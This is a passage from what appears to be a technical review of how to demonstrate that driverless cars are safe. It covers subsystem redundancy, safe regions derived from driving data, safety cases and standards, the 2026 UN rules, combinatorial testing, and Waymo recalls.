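where c limits how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. With c = 1, each subsystem may fail once in about 77,000 cases and the whole system still meets a target of one in a billion. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 230,000 clean examples per subsystem instead of three billion for the whole. But if each pair of subsystems shares 1% of its failures, the bound is nearly 800 times the target.

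Mobileye has built its cars around this idea. According to its *True Redundancy*, one development vehicle can drive on cameras alone, another can drive on radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the production car combines both subsystems. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, explains why the company wants such a low failure rate. Human drivers have roughly one injury accident per 50,000 hours. Even if robotaxis were ten times safer than human drivers, a fleet of 100,000, each driving five hours a day, would have about one injury accident every day. Shashua wants them to be a thousand times safer, which means one failure in 50 million hours.

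Two independent subsystems could reach that level if each failed once in about 7,000 hours, and 21,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show that rate. This fits the claim in Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* that separate subsystems reduce the validation data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

The evidence for independence is mostly reasoning about how sensors work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Cameras and lidar both work less well in fog, heavy rain and snow, but they argue that a camera then tends to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. Shashua's post compares the two subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Neither source reports how often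 two subsystems failed together.

Different technologies can still fail together because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose half of each subsystem's failures happen in the same 1% of driving, such as heavy snow. Each then fails once in 200 cases there. Even if their failures are independent within that 1% and within the other 99%, the rate at which both fail together is about 25 times the product of their overall failure rates.

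Testing independence also takes a lot of data. Showing directly that both subsystems fail together less than once in 10⁸ cases requires 300 million cases without a joint failure. Engineers can use fewer cases by collecting camera failures and checking whether the radar failed too. If the radar worked in all of 300 camera failures, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of the cases where the camera fails. But collecting 300 camera failures takes about three million cases, and the result only supports a joint failure rate below one in a million. Redundancy is attractive because it needs only small data sets, and these are too small to confirm that the subsystems fail independently.

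### Safe regions from recorded driving

RSS derives a safe region from rules. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) instead looks in recorded driving for a region that the car almost never leaves.

They describe each moment by a state, such as the speeds of two cars and the gap between them. A set of states Φ is almost invariant if the probability of leaving Φ at the next time step is below ε. If Φ also contains no crashes, they call it almost safe. To find such a set, they discard recorded states connected to a run that ended in a crash, draw a close-fitting outline around the rest, and replay the recording to count the steps that stay inside.

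The zero-failure bound applies here too, with "leaving the region" in place of "crashing". A record of N independent clean samples supports the bound ε with

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^N$$

The confidence doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the region itself does.

| Data | Numbers per state | Bound on leaving, per step (99.9% confidence) | Share of the state space inside |
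|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers on German motorways, car ahead only | 3 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 58% |
| Human drivers on German motorways, up to six neighbours | 13 | 4 in 10,000 | 35% |
| Waymo's cars, with vehicles and pedestrians | 17 | 9 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Simulated cars, with vehicles and pedestrians | 17 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 1.2% |

The second bound corrects a probable misprint. The published table gives 4 in 100 million, which would require about 170 million samples from 537 kilometres of driving, or one every 3 millimetres. Dimension alone doesn't explain the falling shares, because the data sets also differ.

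These bounds are far from what road safety requires. The distances imply roughly one step per second on the motorway, so even the first bound allows a car to leave its region about once every five hours. The method offers no assurance about states outside the region, though leaving it isn't itself a crash. The bound is also an average over the states that traffic produces, so a small dangerous area inside the outline could go undetected if cars rarely entered it.

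A more basic problem is that Weng and colleagues fit the outline to the same recordings that they then count. This guarantees that crash-free recordings stay inside, so the count doesn't show where the next recording will fall. In many dimensions, recorded states lie far apart, and a new one can easily fall outside. Drawing the outline from half of the data and counting steps in the other half would fix this. Weng and colleagues do acknowledge two other assumptions, that samples are independent and that the next state depends only on the present one. They caution that their results for the motorway drivers and Waymo's cars may not reflect actual safety.

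### A measured rate plus three errors

He and colleagues propose combining proof with measurement, and call the result provable probabilistic safety. They consider it infeasible to prove a complex system safe in every scenario, and they don't trust simulation alone because it can underestimate the risk. Engineers would instead choose a region Ω in which they can prove that f(x) = 0, and show that the risk from everything outside it is below a threshold θ. In simplified notation, the second part holds if

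$$\hat\mu_{\text{out}} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{vehicle}} + E_{\text{environment}} < \theta$$

The first term is the failure rate measured in simulation outside Ω, multiplied by the share of driving that occurs outside Ω. The sampling error arises because engineers can run only a finite number of simulations. The other two errors come from differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one, and between the simulated environment and real roads and traffic.

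For example, the threshold might be one failure in a million scenarios, or 10 in ten million. If the measured rate is 4 in ten million and the sampling, vehicle and environment errors add 1, 2 and 2, the total is 9 and the system passes. If the environment error is 4 instead, the total is 11 and the system fails, although it performed no worse in simulation.

A larger proved region reduces only one of these terms. Suppose engineers had sampled the whole space to obtain those figures, then prove 99% of driving safe and spend all their runs on the rest. The sampling error falls by a factor of ten, from 1 to 0.1, and the total falls from 9 to 8.1. The supplement by He and colleagues shows that the two simulation errors stay the same, because the system doesn't fail inside Ω and wrong probabilities there never affected them. He and colleagues expect the errors to be easier to control when engineers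 have fewer scenarios to model. But proving more of the space safe can't bring the total below the measured rate plus the simulation errors, and engineers have to compare the simulation with real driving to find out how large those errors are.

The vehicle error must be reassessed after every software update. He and colleagues propose repeating the verification each time, using importance sampling to keep pace with the updates. They say they know of no effective solution already in use.

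They describe the proposal as a roadmap. It gives a condition that a proof must meet and suggests methods for each part, but doesn't demonstrate such a proof for a working car. Finding Ω, bounding the sampling error with a practical number of runs, and measuring both simulation errors remain open problems.

### Assumptions that vary with the scenario

A proof needs values for how hard other drivers brake and how fast they drive, which differ between a motorway and a school street. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, calls for different versions of the rules for city, country and motorway traffic, and for different regions and driving cultures. He and colleagues object more generally that suitable assumptions are extremely hard to design for complex environments, and that errors in them can hide the rare cases that matter most.

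Weng and colleagues compared the safe regions of two versions of a simple driving program, and which was larger depended on how the other drivers behaved. One version kept longer distances but braked less hard. In ordinary simulated traffic, its safe region covered 33% of the state space, against 26% for the other version. In emergency-braking tests with a more aggressive car ahead, its region shrank to 6%, against 20% for the other.

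One reply is to set the assumptions separately for each kind of scenario. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) defines scenarios, finds matching cases in recorded traffic, and uses them to derive limits such as the highest speed to reasonably expect from other road users. Carmakers and regulators can also agree on the assumptions. An industry group chaired by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, began work on a standard in 2019. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner based on an extended form of RSS, lists the result as IEEE 2846-2022.

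Limits taken from data have their own failure rate. If none of 10,000 recorded emergency stops exceeded 8 metres per second squared, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 emergency stops do. This is useful because hard braking is much more common than crashes, and most violations of the limit won't cause a crash. But setting separate limits for city streets, snow and lorries leaves fewer recordings for each.

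He and colleagues prefer to draw scenarios from a model trained on real traffic rather than make explicit assumptions outside Ω. Engineers then don't have to write down every limit, but the trained model also contains assumptions, which are harder to inspect. Any mistake in those assumptions becomes part of the environment error.

### How much of the space a proof can cover

Safe regions can also be too conservative to be useful. He and colleagues point out that a method that treats every state outside an invariant set as unsafe will misclassify many harmless states, and that the resulting bound on risk may be too large to be informative. The 17-dimensional region for Waymo's cars filled only 1% of the state space. That share exaggerates the problem because it measures volume, and traffic is concentrated in a small part of the space. But it does show how little of a high-dimensional space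 the recordings can show to be safe.

Learned components make this harder, because the computing time for some proof methods grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He and colleagues suggest describing the region with fewer, more meaningful variables, and accept that this may leave out some rare cases. Better rules can also help. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a version of the rules that lets the car swerve as well as brake needs a much weaker safety condition, so the car doesn't have to keep as far from others.

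Their main reply is that Ω doesn't have to cover everything, because engineers can measure the risk in the rest. This makes a partial proof usable, but how far it reduces the number of random runs depends on how much driving it leaves uncovered. A proof that covers half of all driving only halves the number, and one that covers 90% reduces it tenfold. A proof would have to cover 99.95% of driving to match the roughly 2,000-fold reduction that Feng and colleagues achieved by sampling critical moments in simulated motorway traffic.

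## Fifth view: argue from many partial measures in a safety case

Before a driverless car is deployed, none of the previous four methods can give a failure rate that engineers fully trust. There are no crashes to count yet, coverage isn't a failure rate, importance sampling depends on a simulator, and a proof depends on assumptions about other drivers. Supporters of the fifth view conclude that no single number can be both well defined and measurable before deployment. They would combine this evidence in a safety case and keep revising the case once the cars are on the road.

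### Why one number is not enough

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) gives several reasons why a measure such as accidents per hour is insufficient for complex systems. Engineers struggle to show with enough confidence that a system meets the target. Conditions within an ODD vary so much that results from some are weak evidence about others, and different scenarios may need different limits. The system and its surroundings also change, so past data is an unreliable guide.

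They mention a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, which they trace to the European Union's rules on automated driving. The zero-failure bound requires 30 million hours without a hazardous event to demonstrate that rate, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's whole fleet has driven little more than a third of that distance.

Burton and McDermid distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

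- Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour is, such as how much risk is tolerable or which situations the car must handle.
- Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, for instance when a network meets something unfamiliar.
- Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument itself, including whether its evidence is valid and whether it will stay valid.

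More testing mainly reduces technical uncertainty, but it can't show how much risk the public should accept. The amount of uncertainty depends on the task. Burton and McDermid expect less in reading speed-limit signs than in recognising pedestrians in a city.

They still want a company to define a set of numerical risk indicators at deployment, with target values based on similar systems. The company would adjust the targets as its fleet grows because the same accident rate produces more accidents in a larger fleet, as in Shashua's calculation for robotaxis.

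Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a prominent advocate of safety cases, co-organised a 2024 seminar that reached a similar view. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues write that any attempt to define safety metrics for AI-based systems is "cursed with dimensionality problems". The participants regarded safety as a property of the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. A component can have performance metrics, but these should measure specific requirements rather than general quality.

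### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) sets out such an argument for a learned component. It has separate branches for the claims that the safety requirements are complete, that the training and test data are good enough, and that the trained network performs well enough.

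The paper calls the unknown difference between the failure rate estimated from samples and the rate in operation the "assurance gap". A confidence interval covers only part of this gap, because it accounts for chance and sample size but not for test data that omit some road conditions, or for a measured property that has little to do with crashes. Engineers have to address those problems partly with qualitative arguments.

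### A worked example

A hypothetical robotaxi drives at up to 50 km/h, or 14 metres per second, in a city without snow. The top claim of its safety case is that it is acceptably safe there. One part of the argument has to show that the camera network won't react so late that the car hits a pedestrian.

If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops within about 23 metres of detecting a pedestrian. If pedestrian detection starts at 40 metres, the remaining 17 metres allow for about 1.2 seconds of missed detections. The engineers therefore allow the network to miss a visible pedestrian within 40 metres for more than one second in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters.

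| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirement is strict enough | Stopping-distance calculation, braking tests on wet roads |
| The test recordings represent the city's streets | Coverage of the ODD, checks of the labels, comparison with local traffic data |
| The network meets the requirement | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss of more than one second |
| The car copes with the network's known weaknesses | Simulation and track tests in which it slows down in heavy rain |

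Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. The standard adds safety performance indicators to such an argument. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false.

For the third sub-claim, the company could count the encounters in which lidar tracked a pedestrian within 40 metres for more than a second while the camera network detected nobody. If the fleet has 100,000 encounters a week, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 10 such cases a week on average. The company sets the threshold at 19, which the fleet would reach by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the miss rate doubled, the fleet would have a 62% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week and an 85% chance of reaching it within two weeks.

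Once the count reaches 19, the company withdraws the sub-claim, and the top claim loses its support. The company limits the cars to 36 km/h. At that speed, they stop within about 13 metres of detecting somebody and can tolerate more than two and a half seconds of misses. Engineers then examine the recordings. If most of the missed people were carrying umbrellas, and the test recordings contained few umbrellas, the second sub-claim was wrong too. The company has to collect more recordings, retrain the network and repeat the tests before it raises the speed limit again.

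All this can happen before the car hits anybody. But the indicator doesn't count pedestrians whom both the lidar and the camera network miss, so a low count doesn't prove the claim.

Regulators could respond to indicators in a similar way. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal in which one regulator approves the initial safety case and another monitors accidents in use. If one manufacturer's cars exceed the target accident rate, the regulator works with that manufacturer to improve them. If every manufacturer's cars exceed it, the specification may be wrong, and the regulator revises the rules.

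### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. Koopman has also argued that a better average isn't enough if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose a fleet reduced total deaths from ten to eight but raised pedestrian deaths from two to five. A safety case with a separate claim about pedestrians would reveal this increase, which isn't visible in the total.

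ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. The specification requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and to specify, check and maintain the data sets. They must also analyse how the component could go wrong, test it against its requirements, monitor it in operation, and combine the results in an assurance argument.

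The specification doesn't set how many pedestrians a network may miss, because the acceptable number depends on the rest of the vehicle. ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria, which can be accident rates, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting quantitative ones. The example's figure of 1 in 10,000 would need its own justification.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN vehicle forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The rules are two texts with the same technical basis, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ legally. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation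 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law.

The UN Regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to do so in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country may decide not to adopt the global text, provided it gives the forum its reasons in writing.

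Both texts require four things of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout a system's life
- a safety case for the automated driving system
- tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, with proof that the test environments are credible
- monitoring of the cars in service, with reports of significant safety events to the authorities

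An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, which is less demanding than covering every combination of parameters.

The main safety standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text sets no single performance metric, and neither UN News nor Inside Global Tech reports a maximum crash rate. The rules do contain numbers. For example, one draft amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs confirms a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared in an annex, but this doesn't limit how often a system may fail.

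Manufacturers therefore have to define the comparison concretely. A July 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for them to explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better. A British proposal from May, also on GlobalAutoRegs, mentions both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches.

The choice can change whether a car is judged safe enough. Suppose a manufacturer compares its car with a reference driver who brakes after one second. In the earlier cut-in, that driver avoids the crash on a dry road but not on packed snow. The automated car would have to avoid only the crash on the dry road, even though a faster response would have prevented both. A comparison of crash rates would count the crash on snow, but there is no human crash-rate benchmark for competent and careful drivers.

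The forum's experts are already planning revisions. Their work list on GlobalAutoRegs includes the safety case, indicators that give warning before crashes happen, and end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan has raised concerns about how to trace the causes of accidents in end-to-end systems. These systems would also make the worked example harder to apply, because an end-to-end network may not produce a separate list of detected pedestrians that engineers could check for misses.

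### Confidence in the argument

The main objection to safety cases is that nobody measures how much confidence an argument deserves. The company that wants approval usually writes the argument, and a well-organised document can persuade people even if it is wrong. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case.

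One remedy is to write a second argument about confidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method by Hawkins and colleagues that attaches reasons for confidence to each assumption, each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning. This method makes doubts easier to find, but doesn't produce an overall level of confidence.

A Bayesian network represents the claims and evidence in a safety case as linked variables and calculates how probable each claim is. In the simplest version, the top claim is true only if all the sub-claims are. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of four sub-claims and they are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁴, or 81%. With twenty such sub-claims, it is 36%.

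Sub-claims are rarely independent, since several may rely on the same recordings. Without independence, 95% confidence in each of twenty sub-claims is compatible with any confidence in the top claim from 0 to 95%. The assessor can describe the dependence in detail, but a claim that depends on twenty yes-or-no sub-claims then needs a table of 2²⁰ probabilities, about a million, so the curse of dimensionality affects the argument as well as the coverage of road conditions. Grouping the sub-claims makes the tables smaller but requires further assumptions about how they are related.

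A single judgement can also outweigh a large amount of testing. Suppose an assessor starts with 50% confidence that the pedestrian network meets its requirement. A network that meets it passes the test of 30,000 encounters, to keep the example simple, and one that doesn't has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After a pass, confidence is 95%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the recordings leave out the conditions in which the network fails, so that a bad network would pass anyway. A bad network then passes with a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, and confidence after a pass is

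$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24} \approx 81\%$$

Confidence can't rise above 83%, however many more encounters the company tests from the same source. Reducing the doubt about the recordings from 20% to 10% would raise that limit to 91%. The calculation is useful for deciding where to look for better evidence, but the 20% is still somebody's judgement.

Subjective logic is meant to show such doubt by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and colleagues used formulas of this form for detection in fog. After 30,000 clean encounters, the uncertainty is 2/30,002, or about 0.00007. If the assessor trusts the recordings only 99%, it rises to about 0.01.

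To turn this opinion into a failure rate, the assessor must decide how much of the uncertainty to count as failure. Counting half gives a miss rate of about 1 in 200, 50 times the limit. Counting one part in 100,000 gives 1 in 10 million, far below the limit. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the method can't be used to determine whether the network meets a requirement this strict.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* similarly concludes that quantitative methods, including Bayesian inference and the related Dempster-Shafer theory, need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, and that those values are themselves uncertain and subjective. Troubitsyna and colleagues report a clear divide between researchers who treat the safety argument as a model to compute with and others who see it mainly as a way for people to communicate.

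Safety performance indicators are a partial check on overconfidence. If a company is justifiably 95% confident in each of twenty independent sub-claims, about one should be false, and the chance that four or more are false is only 1.6%. A company whose indicators show that four are false has therefore probably been overconfident. This check works only after deployment and only for claims about frequent events. A claim about fatal crashes could remain untested for hundreds of millions of miles.

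## Do a few factors account for most failures?

Every method that avoids testing all 10¹⁸ combinations in the cut-in scenario assumes that failures depend on only a few contributing conditions, or factors. Testing all triples assumes that three factors are enough to cause a failure. Sampling at critical moments assumes that only one nearby vehicle matters at a time, and RSS checks each nearby vehicle separately. These methods also assume that somebody has listed the relevant factors, whereas counting crashes on the road requires neither assumption.

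### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a function is the number of variables that noticeably affect its value. Suppose the outcome of the eighteen-parameter cut-in depends only on the gap x₁ and the closing speed x₂:

$$f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{18}) = g(x_1, x_2)$$

This function has eighteen variables but an effective dimension of two. Engineers who know which two variables matter need only 100 tests to cover every combination of those variables' values. Otherwise, they can cover all pairs of variables with 959 tests.

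A car can also have a high effective dimension even if each of its failures depends on only a few parameters. It might fail under nine separate pairs of conditions, such as a short gap with a high closing speed, or a slippery road with a tight curve. All eighteen parameters then matter, but each failure needs only two of them, so the same 959 tests include every failing combination. Combinatorial testing relies on each failure needing only a few parameters, which is a weaker condition than low effective dimension.

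In practice, either condition is likely to hold only approximately. In the truck study, for instance, three patterns accounted for only 40% of the variation in lengthwise sensor errors. The exceptions can matter. If a car fails once in 10,000 runs and two factors explain 99% of the failures, the other failures still happen once in a million runs.

A missing factor is a different problem. If a chain across the road affects the outcome, f has a nineteenth variable. A simulator that never includes a chain keeps that variable at its safe value, so the car could pass all 10¹⁸ tests and still drive into a chain.

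### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, have counted how many conditions must coincide to trigger known software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give cumulative figures for six kinds of software:

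| Failures that need at most | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
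| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

No failure needed more than six conditions. If the same were true of the cut-in, about 24 million tests would cover every combination that could cause a failure, and the computer that runs a million simulations a second would finish them in 24 seconds.

The data are limited. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software. It was unclear from some browser and server reports which conditions were necessary. The browser and server counts include the doubtful conditions, so they may overstate the number needed.

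Known failures are also a biased sample, because failures that need many conditions are less likely to have happened yet. Suppose half of a program's faults need two conditions and half need six, and each condition independently holds in a tenth of uses. After 10,000 uses, nearly all the two-condition faults would have appeared, but only about 1% of the six-condition ones. About 99% of the known faults would then need two conditions.

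NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this objection. In several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Such studies are possible only for programs small enough to test exhaustively, and NIST says the method can't guarantee finding every defect.

### From conventional software to driving

Kuhn and colleagues treat such tests as effectively exhaustive only if the software does not depend on complex sequences of events and its variables take a small number of discrete values. Driving meets neither condition. They also warn that the approach may work less well for real-time software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) supports this warning. In its study of train-control programs, tests of all pairs found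 an average of 52% of the planted faults, tests of all triples found 57%, and tests of all four-way combinations found 60%. Planted faults may differ from natural ones, and the paper suggests that including timing in the tests might help find more.

There is also reason to expect learned components to behave differently. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that few conditions combine in software failures because few combine in the code. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. A neural network has no such branches. Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so a network may miss a pedestrian because many slightly unfavourable conditions add up. If it did so whenever at least ten of the eighteen parameters were in their worst tenth, about one random scenario in 490,000 would cause a miss, and the 13,600 random tests that are enough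 to cover all triples would have only a 3% chance of including one.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) extends NIST's finding to machine learning, and *WM-Cov* (2026) tests pairs because driving failures are expected to arise from the interaction of context and behaviour. These are reasons to try the method, but nobody appears to have published a count like NIST's for driving systems or neural networks.

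Individual results are mixed. *ComOpT* (2021) used combinatorial tests on Apollo, an open-source driving system, and found situations in which the simulated car hit crossing pedestrians or couldn't make a simple right turn. A case study in *BayesFLo* (2024) uses fifteen factors to describe automatic braking for a child who runs into the road. High speed and a reflective road surface were enough to cause a failure. By contrast, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) planted seven faults in a simulated car and raised the coverage of road situations from 38% to 68%. Higher coverage correlated only weakly with finding more faults, which suggests that the situations it counted weren't the ones that mattered for those faults.

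### Many rare causes

Koopman doubts that a short list of causes can account for the remaining risk. His paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. One car faces 100 equally common kinds of surprise, so a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and engineers may be able to fix them all. The other faces 100,000 kinds, so the same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those extends the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. In that case, according to Koopman, developers may be unable to make the car safe just by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them.

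The same comparison works for failures per scenario:

| | Ten causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from each cause | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total failure rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Risk removed by fixing one cause | 10% | 0.001% |
| Failures in three million scenarios | 30, about three per cause | 30, almost all from different causes |
| Risk left after fixing every cause found | 5% | 99.97% |
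| Scenarios needed to find half the risk | 690,000 | 6.9 billion |

The two cars fail at the same rate, but one is almost ready for repair, while fixing individual failures would hardly improve the other.

NIST found that each failure needs few conditions, but the number of different causes can still be large. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example involving three ordinary things, a stop sign, a pole and a person. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is leaning on it, the car should stop and then continue. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A thousand ordinary things form 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples, so there could be very many causes even if each involves only two or three things.

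Simulation could cover many of these combinations. A scene that contains ten of the thousand things covers 45 pairs and 120 triples, so covering all the triples would take at least 1.4 million such scenes. But someone would have to list the thousand things and decide what the car should do in each scene.

Nobody yet knows how heavy the tail is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides, and he argued from examples in a later essay. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of somebody carrying a disco ball down the street. Such sights may be endlessly varied, but most are harmless if the car slows down for anything it doesn't recognise.

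*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) reduces this variety by grouping perception failures according to their effect instead of their cause. A disco ball, a dirty lens and a broken sensor can all make the car miss an object or see one that isn't there. The researchers fed six kinds of error to simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. They compared 9,661 of these runs with 8,695 runs without added errors. Five kinds significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction. The sixth, a drift in position along a line, reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

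Six kinds of error are few enough to test thoroughly, although this experiment covered only one type of junction. The tests show how dangerous an error is once it occurs. The classification doesn't provide a failure rate, because the frequency of errors still depends on all the conditions that can cause them, such as disco balls and dirty lenses.

### What recent recalls show

Waymo's recalls offer some evidence from real-world driving. Lists of scenario parameters differ, so the table below assumes a plausible one containing road type, speed limit, weather, road surface, lighting, road works and the kinds of road user present. The last column counts the conditions named in each recall's published description.

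| Recall | Fault | On the list? | Conditions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | The car hit barriers across its path | No | One: the barrier |
| School buses, December 2025 | The car stopped or slowed, then drove on too early | The bus, but not the waiting | Two, in sequence: a stopped bus, then a judgement that the car was in the way |
| Flooding, May 2026 | The car slowed for deep water but didn't stop | Yes | Two: a flooded lane and a higher-speed road |
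| Freeway works, July 2026 | The car entered closed lanes | Yes | One or two: the works, sometimes with another hazard nearby |
| Police signals, November 2026 | The car moved off after losing sight of an officer | No | Three, in sequence: a signal to stop, a blocked view of the officer, a hidden vehicle |

Flooding is the best argument for combinatorial testing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. Tests of every pair of conditions would have included a flooded lane on a fast road. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped operating its cars where such flooding was likely, which removed the combination from the ODD without fixing the software.

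Which failures testing finds depends heavily on which factors are chosen for testing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains, none of which injured anybody. Testing one factor at a time could have revealed the problem, but only if the chosen factors included these barriers and the tests varied their appearance enough.

The school-bus fault came from a software change. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses. A release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions, and the software in some cars then classified the car as blocking the bus and needing to move. Repeating the school-bus scenario with the new software could have revealed the fault, but only if the test continued long enough after the car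 stopped.

The police-signal crash also depended on the order of events. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes how an officer signalled the car to stop, traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. A list that included officers directing traffic, but only ones who stayed visible, would have missed this crash.

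None of the descriptions involves more than three conditions, which is consistent with NIST's figures, but the descriptions probably omit some conditions. If a stopped bus and a waiting car were enough to cause the fault, it would have occurred at almost every such stop, but Waymo's filing says it occurred "in certain circumstances". All four filings named here leave the form's cause field empty or mark it as not reported, even where their text explains part of the cause.

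The failures also recurred after repairs. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo had completed the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The update may not have worked, or similar violations may have had several causes. NHTSA noted that the car in the incident that prompted the original investigation had approached from a side street to the right of the bus. A list of parameters could easily omit the direction of approach.

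Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records 13 cases of cars entering freeway roadworks. One happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, so they are closer to three independent observations than to thirteen. Waymo updated the software in June, but AutoSpies reports 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

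These repetitions count against the extreme case of 100,000 equally rare causes, in which the same failure would hardly ever happen twice. But they are weak evidence about the whole tail, because investigators are more likely to examine a repeated failure than a single odd one. The repetitions also fit Koopman's warning that retraining may not fix a known problem. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes such problems harder to fix, but calls this speculation.

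### Data that would settle the question

A public database of failures, coded by contributing factors, could answer both parts of the question. Engineers could replay each failure in simulation, removing one condition at a time. A condition was necessary if the failure doesn't occur without it. Counting the necessary conditions in each failure would give a table for driving like NIST's. The share of failures with a necessary condition missing from the developer's list would show how complete such lists are.

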